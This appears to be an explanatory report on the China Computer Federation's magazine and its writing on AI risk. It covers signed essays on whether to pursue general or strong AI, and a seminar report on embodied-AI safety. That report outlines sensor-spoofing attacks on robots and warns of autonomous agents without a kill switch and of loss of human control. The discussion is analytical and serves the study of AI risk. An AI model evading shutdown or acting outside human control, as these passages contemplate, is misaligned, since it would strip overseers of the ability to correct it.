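# Communications of the CCF: the China Computer Federation's magazine and its writing on AI risk

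## What the magazine is and what it publishes

The China Computer Federation (CCF, 中国计算机学会) is China's professional society for computing. It dates from 1962 and runs technical committees, regional chapters, the country's programming olympiad for teenagers and an annual congress that draws more than 7,000 people. It now counts 100,000 paid members, up from 55,000 seven years ago (China Computer Federation, 2019). It describes itself as independent, with no government funding and a board elected by its members.

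Sun Ninghui succeeded Mei Hong as president of the China Computer Federation in January 2024, according to the federation's *The Inauguration Ceremony of 13th CCF Board Chair Held in Beijing* (2024). Sun was still president in October 2025 and spoke at that year's congress, according to Harbin Engineering University's *Successful Conclusion of the 22nd China National Computer Congress* (2025).

*Communications of the CCF* (中国计算机学会通讯, CCCF) is the federation's monthly magazine for members. The first issue came out in March 2005. Since May 2025 the magazine has had a new name, a university as co-publisher and a companion newsletter, so it is now harder to say what counts as "the magazine".

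### How the editors make an issue

Shi Yuanchun (史元春, 2018), a professor at Tsinghua University, ran the magazine's themed features from 2012 until early 2017 and wrote a detailed account of the magazine in *横看成岭侧成峰*, a memoir for the 150th issue. According to Shi, the magazine grew out of a reform in 2004, when CCF became a society of individual members. Li Guojie, then CCF's president, thought such a society had to produce scholarship, and became editor-in-chief himself.

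The magazine commissioned its features. The feature editors met twice a year, each having prepared topics they thought were gaining attention and names of people who could write about them. At the meeting, they chose the topics and a guest editor for each, who then recruited the authors. A member of the editorial board worked with the authors on the writing. The magazine all but banned equations and articles that turned into literature surveys, though authors apparently found it hard to stop writing surveys. Li used to tell the board that authors should read more *Scientific American*.

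Before each issue went to press, Li read all of it and emailed the board comments on everything from an article's central idea to its punctuation. Shi recalls waiting for these emails with some dread. The editorial office then had articles revised accordingly. From May 2015, Li also opened every issue with a commentary, reaching forty in a row by August 2018.

Shi mentions no anonymous referees. A forceful editor and a board of senior colleagues screened pieces by asking whether they were new, clear and worth a non-specialist's time. That differs from checking whether a forecast about AI is well supported, so an essay's appearance in CCCF should not count as peer review of its claims.

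### What changed in 2025

In March 2025 Harbin Engineering University (2025) announced that it had changed the name of *Applied Science and Technology*, a journal it founded in 1974, to *Computing*. The National Press and Publication Administration, the state regulator, approved the change and assigned a serial number, and *Computing* became CCF's official journal. The first issue appeared in May 2025. According to the China Computer Federation's *Computing Magazine of CCF Launched May 2025* (2025), members receive both *Computing*, which takes over the academic articles that CCCF used to print, and a separate internal publication, the *CCF Newsletter*, which carries the society's news and views.

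The two partners describe the legal position a little differently. CCF calls the journal a joint publication. The university lists itself as sponsor, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as supervisor, and CCF as the body that "guides" the journal. Openly published periodicals in China need a supervising body, so the ministry's name does not by itself show closer political control than before. However, CCF stresses its independence, and its main journal is now inside the ordinary state licensing system.

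The university explained the move in general terms, citing "disciplinary trends and market demands" and support for its own work in information science. CCF's motive has to be inferred, but most likely it wanted its articles to have the standing of a registered journal, which it could get by taking over an existing licence. A registered journal has a serial number and DOIs (the permanent identifiers that scholars use in citations), which an internal bulletin lacks.

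The editors are now Liu Yunhao, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Yu Zhiwen, a vice-president of the university who signed the agreement with CCF. Harbin Engineering University's *First Editorial Board of HEU-Sponsored Journal Computing Established* (2026) reports a board of 54 and eight columns for "original research and applied practices". This sounds more like an academic journal than the storytelling magazine Li wanted, though the recent contents still look much like the old ones. The same event in Xi'an marked CCCF's twentieth anniversary, so the people in charge evidently regard the new journal as a continuation. The volume numbers restarted at 1 in May 2025, but every DOI still contains the old initials, and CCCF remains a convenient name for the magazine before and after the change.

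A non-member can see a good deal. The university's website lists the contents of each issue in English, with links to an abstract and a PDF for every item. The articles are in Chinese, so someone who reads only English can usually read only the abstract. Some older pieces, such as Shi's memoir, are on their authors' university websites. The newsletter is hard for non-members to follow because it is an internal publication sent to members.

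### The kinds of text, and what each is evidence of

The magazine's mix of content has been fairly stable. The CCF's *《中国计算机学会通讯》2011年第7期出版* (2011) describes an issue with a themed feature on data-intensive computing, four columns, two memorial pieces, a translation from *Communications of the ACM* (the American computing society's magazine) and a speech by Li on the federation's coming elections. One of the columns summed up a CCF forum that called for a national strategy on cyberspace, so the magazine was publishing policy advocacy before large models arrived.

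Signed essays and columns are the easiest to interpret. Each is evidence of what one person thinks and, to a lesser extent, of what the editors wanted members to read. Some of these writers are unusually influential. The February 2026 issue of Computing Magazine of the CCF (2026), for instance, has a six-page essay on the boundaries of AI by Li Guojie, a founding editor and former president. Li will get a hearing that a junior lecturer would not, but CCF has not adopted the essay's argument by printing it.

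A themed feature presents a field's technical agenda as its guest editor sees it. In October 2025, Computing Magazine of the CCF (2025) gave 62 pages to chips that compute inside their own memory, with an introduction by Jin Hai, a CCF vice-president. The July 2025 feature in Computing Magazine of the CCF (2025) covered basic software for AI. Because the editors commission these features, they show which problems well-placed researchers think deserve attention and money. They are a poor guide to disagreements within the field, since a guest editor picks the authors and is expected to give the set a single point of view.

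Reports of society meetings come closest to a group position. The most important for AI are those of the Xiuhu meetings (秀湖会议, "Beautiful Lake Seminars" in the magazine's English), to which CCF invites around twenty experts at a time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Revolution of Higher Education*, as the magazine translates the title of *人工智能与高等教育变革*, is a typical example. It reports on a three-day meeting in Suzhou in May 2025 that covered four topics and produced a statement of consensus and a set of proposals. Participants negotiate these statements, which include only what nobody objected to strongly enough to keep out and don't show who wanted more. Where a report also summarizes individual talks, the summaries are often more revealing than the agreed points.

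These reports no longer all appear in one place. The October 2025 issue of *Computing* printed two of them. Another, on the safety of embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot), has the layout of a CCF periodical, the date July 2025 and the page numbers 2 to 10. It presumably ran in the newsletter, because that month's *Computing* has a column by Liu on page 5 and an article on data-centric AI starting on page 6. Anyone who searches only the journal's website will therefore miss some of the CCF experts' collective statements.

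The rest of the magazine is news items, obituaries and interviews with prize-winners, which are better evidence of whom the society honours than of what its members believe. Translations are easy to mistake for Chinese opinion. For example, a two-page item on protecting language models from jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) lists an English-language writer first and a Chinese name second, which suggests that it is a translation.

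### Three terms that cause trouble in English

*Anquan* (安全) means both safety (freedom from accidental harm) and security (protection from attack). Chinese has no everyday pair of words that separates the two, and a single article can switch between the two meanings. In *具身智能安全*, the seminar report on embodied AI, Lu (陆), Huang (黄) and colleagues (2025) use the word both for defence against attackers who feed a robot false sensor signals and for the danger of a robot going out of control and hurting someone.

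The report recommends that China make the key hardware and software for embodied AI at home to ensure the technology's *anquan*, a word that can mean "safety" or "security". The participants clearly meant security, in the sense of supply chains and foreign leverage, since they go on to mention the security of the industry and China's voice abroad. Translating the word as "safety" would produce an odd engineering claim, that Chinese parts injure fewer people. A headline that Chinese experts had called for "AI safety" could be based on a sentence like this one.

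The second term is 通用人工智能, which can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks, or merely "general-purpose AI". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "general purpose AI" when it translated Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), a news interview with the dean of Peking University's AI institute. The translator argued in a note that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. That may be right in general, but the choice is debatable for this interview, because Zhu asks for a machine that can take on unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions based on values, which is a lot more than general-purpose software. The magazine's own translators used "artificial general intelligence" throughout the English abstract of *通用人工智能是发展AI的主要方向吗?*, an August 2026 essay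 on whether AGI should be the main goal of AI development.

Lu and colleagues record a consensus that embodied AI is the most likely path towards 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. If it means AGI, a group of Chinese specialists has jointly named the most likely route to human-level machine intelligence, which matters to anyone worried about such machines. If it means general-purpose AI, they have agreed that robots able to do many different jobs will most likely come from putting large models into bodies, which hardly anyone in robotics would dispute.

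The report's use of 通用人工智能 is ambiguous. Its summary of a talk by the technical director of the robot maker Unitree describes the difficulties of putting 通用人工智能 technology into physical robots, which is consistent with something engineers already have. But the report also refers to a "path towards" 通用人工智能, which suggests a goal not yet reached. An accurate translation should preserve this ambiguity.

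Strong AI (强人工智能) refers more clearly to a machine with a mind or abilities like a human's, but Chinese authors disagree about whether it has to be conscious. One author can therefore call strong AI impossible and another call it imminent without contradicting each other. Chinese computer scientists also use the term when they discuss threats to human survival, as in the seminar report's passage on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. A search for "AGI" alone would miss that passage.

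### A count of three issues

The table below covers the July 2025, October 2025 and February 2026 issues of *Computing*, three of the roughly twenty published since the relaunch. It sorts items by English title, and an item can appear in more than one column. The article on jailbreaks, for example, is about both large models and safety. Safety and security share a column for the reason given above.

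| Issue | Items | AGI | Large models | Safety or security | Ethics or governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| October 2025 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| February 2026 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The magazine regularly covers large models, mostly how to build, run or use them. Two of the nine items present Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Ant Group's Ling. The Ling article is the only one with AGI in its title.

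Three of the five pieces under safety or security are mainly about security: one on software supply chains, one on AI security threats to the power grid, and an interview with a specialist in software vulnerabilities. Only the short jailbreak piece and an eleven-page article on alignment are clearly about how a model itself behaves. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour fit human values and intentions. Yaodong Yang of Peking University, who co-wrote the alignment article, also spoke at the embodied AI seminar, so the article and the seminar are not independent signs of wide interest in the subject.

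Titles are only a rough guide to what articles discuss. Li's essay on the boundaries of AI falls into none of the four columns, although it obviously concerns how far AI can go, and an article that calls large models in education a "double-edged sword" may well discuss ethics. Three issues are also too few to support a percentage, and February 2026 may not be typical, since three of its first five titles are about boundaries. The zero for governance is the least reliable figure in the table because the society's "views" now appear in the newsletter, which the count leaves out.

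## Signed essays on whether to pursue general AI

Someone can oppose building general AI because they think it can't be done, because the money and talent would do more good elsewhere, or because success would be dangerous. Faster progress in AI makes the first objection less plausible and the third more worrying. The CCCF essays mostly sound cautious, but their authors rely on different objections and would change their minds for different reasons.

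The magazine has carried such essays for over a decade. In June 2015 Wang Weilian (王威廉, 2015), then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory") whether the technological singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, was science or junk science. Wang was answering a blog post by a political science graduate that had spread on WeChat in Chinese translation. The post compared the birth of a superintelligence to the arrival of an almighty god, and Wang complained that its hand-drawn charts had no real data behind them. By early 2018 the subject was respectable enough for two well-known professors to write about it in successive issues.

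### Li Guojie's argument for bounded intelligence

In August 2026, Li Guojie, now CCF's honorary chair, published *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?* (Li, 2026). His field is mainly computer architecture and parallel algorithms. He starts with the competing definitions of AGI and the tests of generality, then asks when AGI might arrive and whether current machine learning can produce it. He concludes that the main goal should be "trustworthy and usable AI", not LLM-AGI, meaning general AI reached by extending large language models.

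The abstract gives these steps without the reasoning, but Li (2025), in *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology*, had covered much of the same ground for another journal. There he complained that OpenAI was pursuing AGI without a strict definition, and offered three possible meanings of "general":

- The system can solve every problem that people can solve.
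- The system can solve every problem that some formal model can describe, such as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer).
- The system accepts any problem within the range of what it can perceive, and tries to solve it.

The second would be far beyond any human. A chatbot that attempts whatever text or image a user gives it arguably already meets the third. So two people can agree about what current models do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

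Li treats generality as a matter of degree. An AI system that is useful across one industry is already somewhat general, and it needs only the common sense its job requires. If that is right, a single pass mark for AGI makes little sense, and a test can only measure how wide a system's range is. Li expected AGI to arrive gradually rather than through a single invention. Gradual progress would give governments more time to react, but no obvious moment to call a halt.

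Li's doubts about the current route concern scaling, which means improving models by adding parameters, data and computing power. He wrote that scaling "may have hit a ceiling", relying heavily on the views of two researchers. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), saw no future in trying to reach AGI through language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that usable new training data had almost run out.

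Li hedged this heavily, however. People have been announcing the end of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, for many years, but companies keep finding ways to extend it. Li thought that models might likewise keep growing for some years. He also noted that models do better when given more computing power while answering. His prediction that one method would run out is much weaker than a claim that no descendant of today's language models could ever reach AGI.

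His economic points are stronger. Training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million in computing, and investors saw a $600 billion gap between what AI was expected to earn and what companies were spending on infrastructure, though Li expected AI revenue to pass $600 billion eventually. He called the shortage of computing power the near-term bottleneck for AI, yet computing centres that mainly served companies were using only 10–15% of their capacity. American firms still believed that whoever had the most computing power would win. But if computing power is scarce and poorly used, it is reasonable to ask whether the biggest possible model is the best use of it.

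Li's alternative is "bounded intelligence" (有边界的智能), AI built for a defined range of tasks. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?* proposes developing "data center AGI" and specialised AI in parallel. The first track probably feeds the second, since in 2025 Li called it an urgent task to distil general models into models for particular industries. (Distilling means training a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one does.)

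This makes it hard to count Li as an opponent of general AI. A country that followed the plan would still build large general models in its data centres. The plan also looks odd given the doubts about the route, because if current methods can't produce AGI, it's unclear what the data centres would run. Li most likely means general-purpose AI here, which the Chinese term also covers.

### What changed between January 2025 and August 2026

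In January 2025 Li told readers not to get caught up in what AGI is or care too much about when it might arrive. Nineteen months later he wrote a seven-page essay on both questions. His practical advice barely changed. In the earlier article, he had already explained why nobody needs to pursue "absolute, unconditional" AGI and called for technology that works within a certain range. The later essay makes "trustworthy", previously one of several desirable properties, part of the name of the goal, and gives general AI a separate track.

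Li's account of the danger changed more. In 2025 he worried about autonomy. People want AI systems to act on their own, because only such systems can cope with complicated surroundings, but people also want to stay in control. Li called autonomy and loss of control "almost synonyms" and said anyone who wants real autonomy has to give up complete control.

His answer was to limit both. He thought people could use systems they didn't fully understand as long as they were unlikely to do great harm, much as the Chinese have used traditional medicine for thousands of years without a good explanation of it. But he treated limits on the autonomy of AI agents as a matter of human safety. He wanted clear rules on which autonomous technologies nobody may build, and strong supervision, as there are for nuclear weapons and gene editing. In the same article, he warned against missing the opportunity of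 AI for fear of losing control of it.

In February 2026, *Where are the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence?* (Li, 2026) described the threat to civilisation more specifically, as "unconscious intelligence" that keeps changing the real world, outside human constraints and without a "kill switch". Li thinks people are wrong to fear conscious AI instead, and wants them to stop using phrases such as "machine values". In his view, AI should extend the will of human society and not become a second mind beside it.

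*What kind of discipline is artificial intelligence exactly?* (Li, October 2025), published in the months in between, helps explain this. Li describes AI as a new way of solving complex problems that goes beyond simulating people, and as a science that doesn't yet have an agreed paradigm. If AI isn't meant to copy people, human-level intelligence is a strange goal, and whether the machine is conscious matters much less than what it does.

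### Zhou Zhihua on leaving strong AI alone

Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, published the two-page essay *关于强人工智能* ("On Strong AI") in the January 2018 issue. *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019), a set of slides for a conference on beneficial AGI, quotes in English what is probably the essay's main claim. The slide attributes the quotation to Zhou without giving a source, but the subject and date fit the essay.

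According to the quotation, humanity will probably face "the greatest survival crisis" the day strong AI emerges, so serious researchers who really believe their efforts will produce results "should not touch strong AI".

Zhou addresses both whether researchers can build strong AI and whether they should. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) later surveyed people on the same two questions. The argument about whether researchers should build strong AI doesn't depend on whether they can. They have little reason to try if they expect to fail, and a strong reason not to if they expect to succeed. Evidence that strong AI is feasible therefore doesn't refute Zhou, and if anything makes the warning more urgent.

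Zhou's public remarks on feasibility from the same period are mild. Nanjing University's *Professor Zhi-Hua Zhou, Active Both in Cutting-Edge Research and Science Popularization* reproduces a *People's Daily* profile of November 2017. In it, Zhou says that strong AI often appears in science fiction films, while scientists mainly work on narrow systems that help with daily tasks. He compares AI to aircraft, which people built after watching birds. Planes fly higher and farther than birds, he says, but they are less flexible and can't reproduce. Zhou is describing what researchers were doing in 2017, and he gives no reason to think that strong AI is impossible.

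Zhou took the same position four years later. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, a forum that Zhao (2022) edited for *National Science Review*, he saw no need to create self-conscious organisms that might disobey people "or even take the place of human beings". He added that most AI researchers only want to make tools, and that better communication would help a public that feels threatened. His point about researchers' aims is weak, because their intentions are some evidence of what they will try to build, but not much evidence of what they will end up with.

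Two other objections to Zhou seem more serious. One is that the rule only restrains people who accept it. Tse also quotes a Tencent vice-president, Yao Xing, who named AGI as one of the three strategic directions of the company's AI lab. If Tencent carries on, a cautious professor who leaves the field changes who builds strong AI, but perhaps not whether it gets built. Zhou could reply that a norm has to start with somebody, and that scientists have kept away from some dangerous research before. But the argument is incomplete without a way to get everyone else to hold back, and the quotation doesn't include one.

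The other objection concerns consciousness. In the 2022 forum, Zhou worried about artificial organisms with a self. A researcher could avoid making those and still build a capable agent that has no inner life and that nobody can switch off, which is what Li warned about in February 2026. Li's warning covers more of what companies are building, so it is the better argument on this point.

### Replies from people who want to prepare for general AI

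In the February 2018 issue, Huang Tiejun of Peking University replied with *也谈强人工智能* (roughly "More on strong AI"). Chinese writers often use this phrasing to title a rejoinder. Huang also chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research organisation. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* includes Huang among the experts whose views on AI carry most weight with the interested Chinese public.

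Huang had already said that human-level AI was coming. Responding to the open letter on AI that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed, he gave an optimistic estimate of 15 to 30 years, which Tse quotes.

Huang's proposed response is clearer in a later paper written with six others, including Gao Wen, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They agree with Zhou that strong AI could be a major danger to humanity. They trace the risk to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that people can't control. They propose assessing a system by its abilities, motivations and behaviour.

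The paper proposes remedies for two stages. During research, scientists should check the theory, make models interpretable, agree on technical standards and strictly limit the system's basic values. Once the system is in use, operators should prevent people from causing harm with it, select its motivations and give it human values. The paper also recommends international cooperation and training more specialists in strong AI.

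Zhou and Huang agree about the danger of strong AI, but disagree about whether researchers can do anything about it except stay away from the work. Training more specialists looks sensible if someone is going to build strong AI anyway, but reckless if abstaining could prevent that. Neither man's expertise in machine learning settles whether abstaining could work, because that depends on companies and governments.

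Huang and Li disagree about where to place control. Li dislikes even the phrase "machine values", while Liu and colleagues want to put human values into the machine. Some of this disagreement is about words, since an engineer can use "values" to mean whatever a system reliably tends to do, without claiming that it cares about anything. But the two approaches also depend on different conditions. A kill switch works only if people notice the trouble in time and the system can't stop them from using it. Instilled values work only if someone can check that they took hold, and Liu and colleagues themselves list uninterpretable models as a source of risk. It would be prudent to have both safeguards.

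Outside the magazine, Song-Chun Zhu, the Peking University dean whose interview Yuan summarised, accepts much of Li's criticism of language models but still wants China to pursue general AI. He favours trying several other routes at once, including models of human cognition, new algorithms and "small data". Li also likes some of these ideas. In 2025 he called the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, a possible shortcut for AI research, and he cited the view that 50 well-designed examples can be enough to teach a network a task such as spotting defects. The two differ mainly over whether to pursue general AI at all, so Li would need more than the failings of language models to persuade Zhu.

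### How the three reasons hold up

| Reason not to pursue general AI | Who relies on it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | Tan Tieniu, for a machine with the whole of human intelligence; Li, partly, for language models | Machines that do what the argument rules out |
| Poor strategy | Li, mainly; Tan | General models that do industry's jobs better and more cheaply than specialised ones |
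| Dangerous | Zhou, mainly; Li, for autonomous systems nobody can switch off | A dependable way to control machines more capable than people |

Tan Tieniu, a pattern-recognition researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke at the same 2022 forum as Zhou. He called an AI agent with the whole of human intelligence "neither possible nor necessary" and said that special-purpose algorithms were enough, a view that anticipates Li's bounded intelligence. But Tse quotes an earlier remark, made by early 2019, in which Tan called the leap from narrow to general AI an "inevitable trend". Tan may have changed his mind, or he may have meant a broadly useful system in the earlier remark and an artificial human in 2022.

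Claims of impossibility have held up worst. The forum's chair, the computer scientist Lin Huimin, said that only humans can write programs, because no computer can generate a program from arbitrary requirements. In Zhao's account, Lin infers a practical limit from a mathematical one. But humans can't write a program for every requirement either, and language models now routinely write working software from ordinary requests.

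Li made a similar claim in 2025, that large models imitate existing knowledge and don't explore original knowledge. By autumn 2026 AI systems had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so the claim is wrong as it stands. Li could still defend a narrower version, because he was contrasting models with people who form a theory when data are scarce or contradictory and then test it by experiment, and a proof needs no experiment. The more optimistic parts of his article have held up better. He reported, with apparent approval, the mathematician Terence Tao's prediction that AI would match or beat the best human mathematicians within ten years, and he suggested that large models were more than parrots and had formed a world model with some power of prediction.

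None of this affects Zhou's argument, and it makes Li's worry about systems without a kill switch more pressing. Most of the strategic case also still holds, because a model that can prove theorems may still be an expensive way to inspect factory parts. The weakest part of that case is the assumption that general and specialised AI compete for the same money. If Chinese industry gets its specialised models by distilling general ones, as Li recommends, their quality will depend a good deal on how good the general models are.

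## Meeting reports and themed features on AI safety

Unlike the essays by Li, Zhou and Huang, which each give one person's view, the Xiuhu meetings end in negotiated statements. The 21st meeting, on embodied AI, is the most relevant to AI risk. Lu and colleagues wrote it up in July 2025 as "Embodied AI safety: meaning and governance" (translated title). "Safety" here translates *anquan*, which also means security, and most of the report is about security.

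The page headers also suggest that the write-up ran in the newsletter, since they give a month and a column name, "Society Forum", but no volume or issue number. Xiuhu reports used to have both numbers. *开源生态的挑战* ("Challenges of the open-source ecosystem") (Gao, Yang, He and colleagues, 2024), the report on the seventh meeting, appeared in volume 20, issue 5 of CCCF. Whether it ran in the newsletter or the magazine, the embodied AI report reached the magazine's old readership.

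### How the meeting worked

CCF invited more than 20 specialists from universities and companies. They met in five sessions: the general outlook, algorithms and control, the link between digital and physical systems, multimodal models and alignment, and communications and data. Each session had four or five speakers, followed in all but the first by a discussion in which participants agreed on two or three points. The report ends with five points of consensus and three recommendations from the meeting as a whole.

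It summarises 23 talks. University researchers gave 20 and a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave one. The other two speakers came from companies, He Yinjun from Unitree and Wu Bingzhe from Tencent's AI lab. The consensus is therefore mostly academic. Much of the audience worked on security. Zhu Haojin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of the two executive chairs, spoke about how cyberattacks cause physical harm.

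The summaries were written by seven compilers, none of whom gave a talk. They follow much the same pattern, in which a speaker identifies a "core scientific problem" and then points to future research. The speakers may have been blunter in their talks than the summaries suggest.

Lu and colleagues don't give a date for the 21st meeting. The 27th took place in May 2025, so the 21st was presumably earlier, and its participants were probably discussing models from early 2025 or before.

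### Why a robot is harder to protect than a chatbot

A chatbot takes in and puts out data, but a robot also takes in light, sound and force. Its sensors turn these into numbers, its software treats the numbers as facts about the world, and its motors act on the result. Someone can change the robot's decisions by disturbing a sensor from outside, without breaking into its software, and anyone who does break in can move a heavy metal arm.

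Zhu divided the weak points into perception, decision and execution. An attacker can feed the sensors false signals, corrupt the model that makes the decisions, or tamper with the commands that reach the motors. Ji Xiaoyu of Zhejiang University traced the problem to mismatches between physical signals and their digital representation. Ji described the results as "mental hallucinations", in which the robot misjudges its situation, and "bodily loss of control", in which it moves abnormally or dangerously. Hu Pengfei of Shandong University added that such attacks can get past defences that monitor only networks and data.

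A fault can cross from one side to the other without an attacker. For example, a worn sensor can produce the same false reading as a hostile signal. Most of the talks concentrated on attackers, but Jiang Shuqiang, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a more balanced list, saying that a robot finding its way around must not have crooked eyes, a muddled brain, biased learning or lame feet.

Li Mohan of Guangzhou University described industrial risk at the level of the robot, the workshop and the company. Interference with one robot may stop a task or make it dangerous. An intruder in the workshop's network can disrupt the production schedule. At company level, an attack through services open to the outside could disrupt an entire supply chain.

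Ji proposed building protection into sensors at the design stage, and compared this to editing genes before birth instead of vaccinating afterwards. This approach makes sense for new robots but does little to protect those already in use.

Compression creates a different problem. The largest models have around a trillion parameters, too many for the computer inside a robot. The maker can either run the model in a data centre and connect the robot to it, or compress the model to fit. Participants in the communications session called absolute low latency (no perceptible delay) a "false proposition", because many robots can tolerate some delay. But they accepted that a self-driving car needs either a very fast connection or enough computing power on board. Self-driving cars, which are among the fastest machines operating around people, therefore have one of the strongest reasons to use a compressed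 model.

Engineers shrink models by pruning, which removes connections that contribute little, and by quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. The participants agreed that researchers haven't studied the effect on safety enough. They didn't describe a mechanism, but one possibility is that shrinking a model weakens its trained refusal of dangerous instructions. A company that checks only whether the smaller model still drives a car well could miss this. The participants wanted strict safety assessments of models on devices, along with guardrails that run checks before or after the model runs.

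Yang Yaodong of Peking University distinguished internal from external safety. Internal safety is a model's ability to follow human values unprompted when it makes real decisions. External safety is its ability to withstand interference, including deliberate attacks and situations unlike its training. External safety is easier to test, since a tester can attack a robot or put it somewhere unfamiliar. Yang saw verification as part of the core problem of internal safety. Good behaviour in a test doesn't show that the robot will behave well when nobody prompts it.

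Yang also argued that a robot needs a kind of alignment that a chatbot doesn't. Developers align a chatbot with data and human preferences, but a robot's decisions must also fit physical feedback and the laws of physics. A care robot needs both kinds of alignment, because it can injure someone either by misjudging the force needed to lift them or by carrying out an order it should have refused.

The participants adopted this view and wanted the two kinds of alignment to verify and complement each other. This approach has limits, because physical feedback can show that a plan will drop the patient but not whether the patient wanted to be moved.

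### What the participants agreed on

The five points of consensus are, in brief:

1. Embodied AI is the most likely path to AGI (or to general-purpose AI, since the Chinese term is ambiguous) and a typical "new quality productive force", an official phrase for growth driven by technology.
2. Combining large models with robots creates more complicated risks, and a system out of control would have serious consequences, so research and test standards are urgent.
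3. Researchers should pay particular attention to problems that cross from the digital to the physical side.
4. They should develop ways to protect people who interact with robots from bodily harm.
5. Safety work has to cover a system's whole life, combine hardware and software protection, and involve other disciplines in questions of liability, regulation and ethics.

The first point in the Xiuhu participants' statement about safety is an optimistic claim that predates the meeting. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide embrace of embodied AI as a critical pathway to AGI, whereas many American and European scientists and companies see language models as the most promising route.

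Their recommendations name no addressee, though it is fairly clear who would have to act:

- Researchers and standards bodies should build a safety framework, common standards and a test platform that cover the whole life of a system.
- Government and industry should make the key hardware and software in China and secure the supply chain.
- Universities and companies should work together more closely and train people across disciplines.

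The table compares the talks with the agreed text. The counts come from the published summaries, which may leave out subjects that speakers raised.

| Subject | Talks that raise it (of 23) | Agreed points of a session | Final consensus | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards, benchmarks or evaluation systems | 4 | Yes, for models on devices | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | 6 | No | No | No |
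| Alignment with human values | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Legal liability | 0 | Yes | Yes, as a research question | No |
| Domestic hardware and software | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Threat to human survival | 1 | No | No | No |

Interpretability, the effort to understand why a model does what it does, is the most surprising omission from the agreed text. Jin Yaochu of Westlake University said that the "black box" nature of robot swarms directly hinders any assessment of their safety. Tao Jianhua of Tsinghua University discussed ways to probe the inner workings of large models, and four other speakers also raised the subject. If Jin is right, a test platform will be less informative than the recommendation implies, because testers will see what a swarm did without knowing why.

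The drafters included a call for domestic production. According to the summaries, several speakers discussed supply-chain security, but none called for Chinese-made parts. Someone may have raised the idea in the discussion, or the drafters may have added it because it is a common request in Chinese technology policy.

The technical case for domestic production is reasonable. A company that designs its own sensors can build in the protection Ji wanted, and Lü Yongqiang of Tsinghua argued for trusted chips as the foundation of a secure robot. But a misleading signal can fool a Chinese sensor as easily as a foreign one if the two have the same design. Domestic production lets China fix this weakness itself, but someone still has to develop the fix, so the standards and tests would probably do more for safety.

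The final consensus was weaker on liability than the earlier discussion. In the session on algorithms and control, participants said the law had gaps, citing the unclear responsibility for a self-driving car crash, and called for legislation. The final consensus lists liability among the "new social problems" that need interdisciplinary research, and the recommendations do not include legislation.

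Attacks that cross from the physical to the digital side widen this gap. If a false signal causes a crash, the victim might blame the attacker, the sensor's maker, the model's developer, the company that compressed the model, or the carmaker. Agreed test standards would help a court decide whether each company had taken reasonable care, but they wouldn't settle who compensates the victim if all the companies had done so.

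Participants in the algorithms session also agreed that designers should set clear limits on what an embodied system may do in each task. This is close to Li Guojie's idea of bounded intelligence, but the participants wanted the limits for safety and still hoped the field would lead to something general.

### One talk on human survival

Tian Chen (田臣) of Nanjing University gave the only talk whose summary mentions a threat to human survival. Tian warned that once AI agents can act physically, humans may no longer be the only dominant intelligence on Earth. Citing neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists, Tian said strong AI could bring mass unemployment and an extreme concentration of wealth, and might threaten humanity's existence.

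Tian wanted researchers to look beyond the technical safety of single systems and study how intelligent machines and human society can be safe together. This would include the behaviour of individual agents, the economy, social structure and ethical norms. Zhou Zhihua, at the same university, had told serious researchers not to work on strong AI, but in the compilers' account Tian asks for more research and does not mention stopping.

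Tian's talk came in the session on communications and data, between talks on data privacy in large models and privacy in networked sensors. The session ended with agreed points about communication between different kinds of device and how much delay a robot can tolerate, but none of them came from Tian's talk.

The final consensus does mention systems getting out of control (失控). In the Xiuhu report, the word means something closer to a driver losing control of a car. English writing on AI risk often uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, so an English reader could easily connect the word with Tian's warning. The introduction to the opening session lists the possible results of this loss of control as harm to the surroundings, equipment and people, and even threats to society and national security, but not human extinction.

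The consensus proposes test standards, which suit the problem of malfunctioning robots but do much less to address Tian's concerns. A robot that passes every safety test can still put people out of work, and testing one robot is little help in predicting who will hold power in a society with millions of them.

It is unclear whether the other 22 speakers share Tian's fears. CCF had asked them about the safety of robots, and a specialist in sensor security has little reason to bring up extinction in a short talk. The compilers kept Tian's warning in, so the subject was evidently acceptable in a CCF publication. But if the opening point of the consensus means AGI, the participants endorsed the most likely path to the kind of machine Tian was worried about. The agreed text doesn't say what should happen if such a machine is built.

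### Other reports and features

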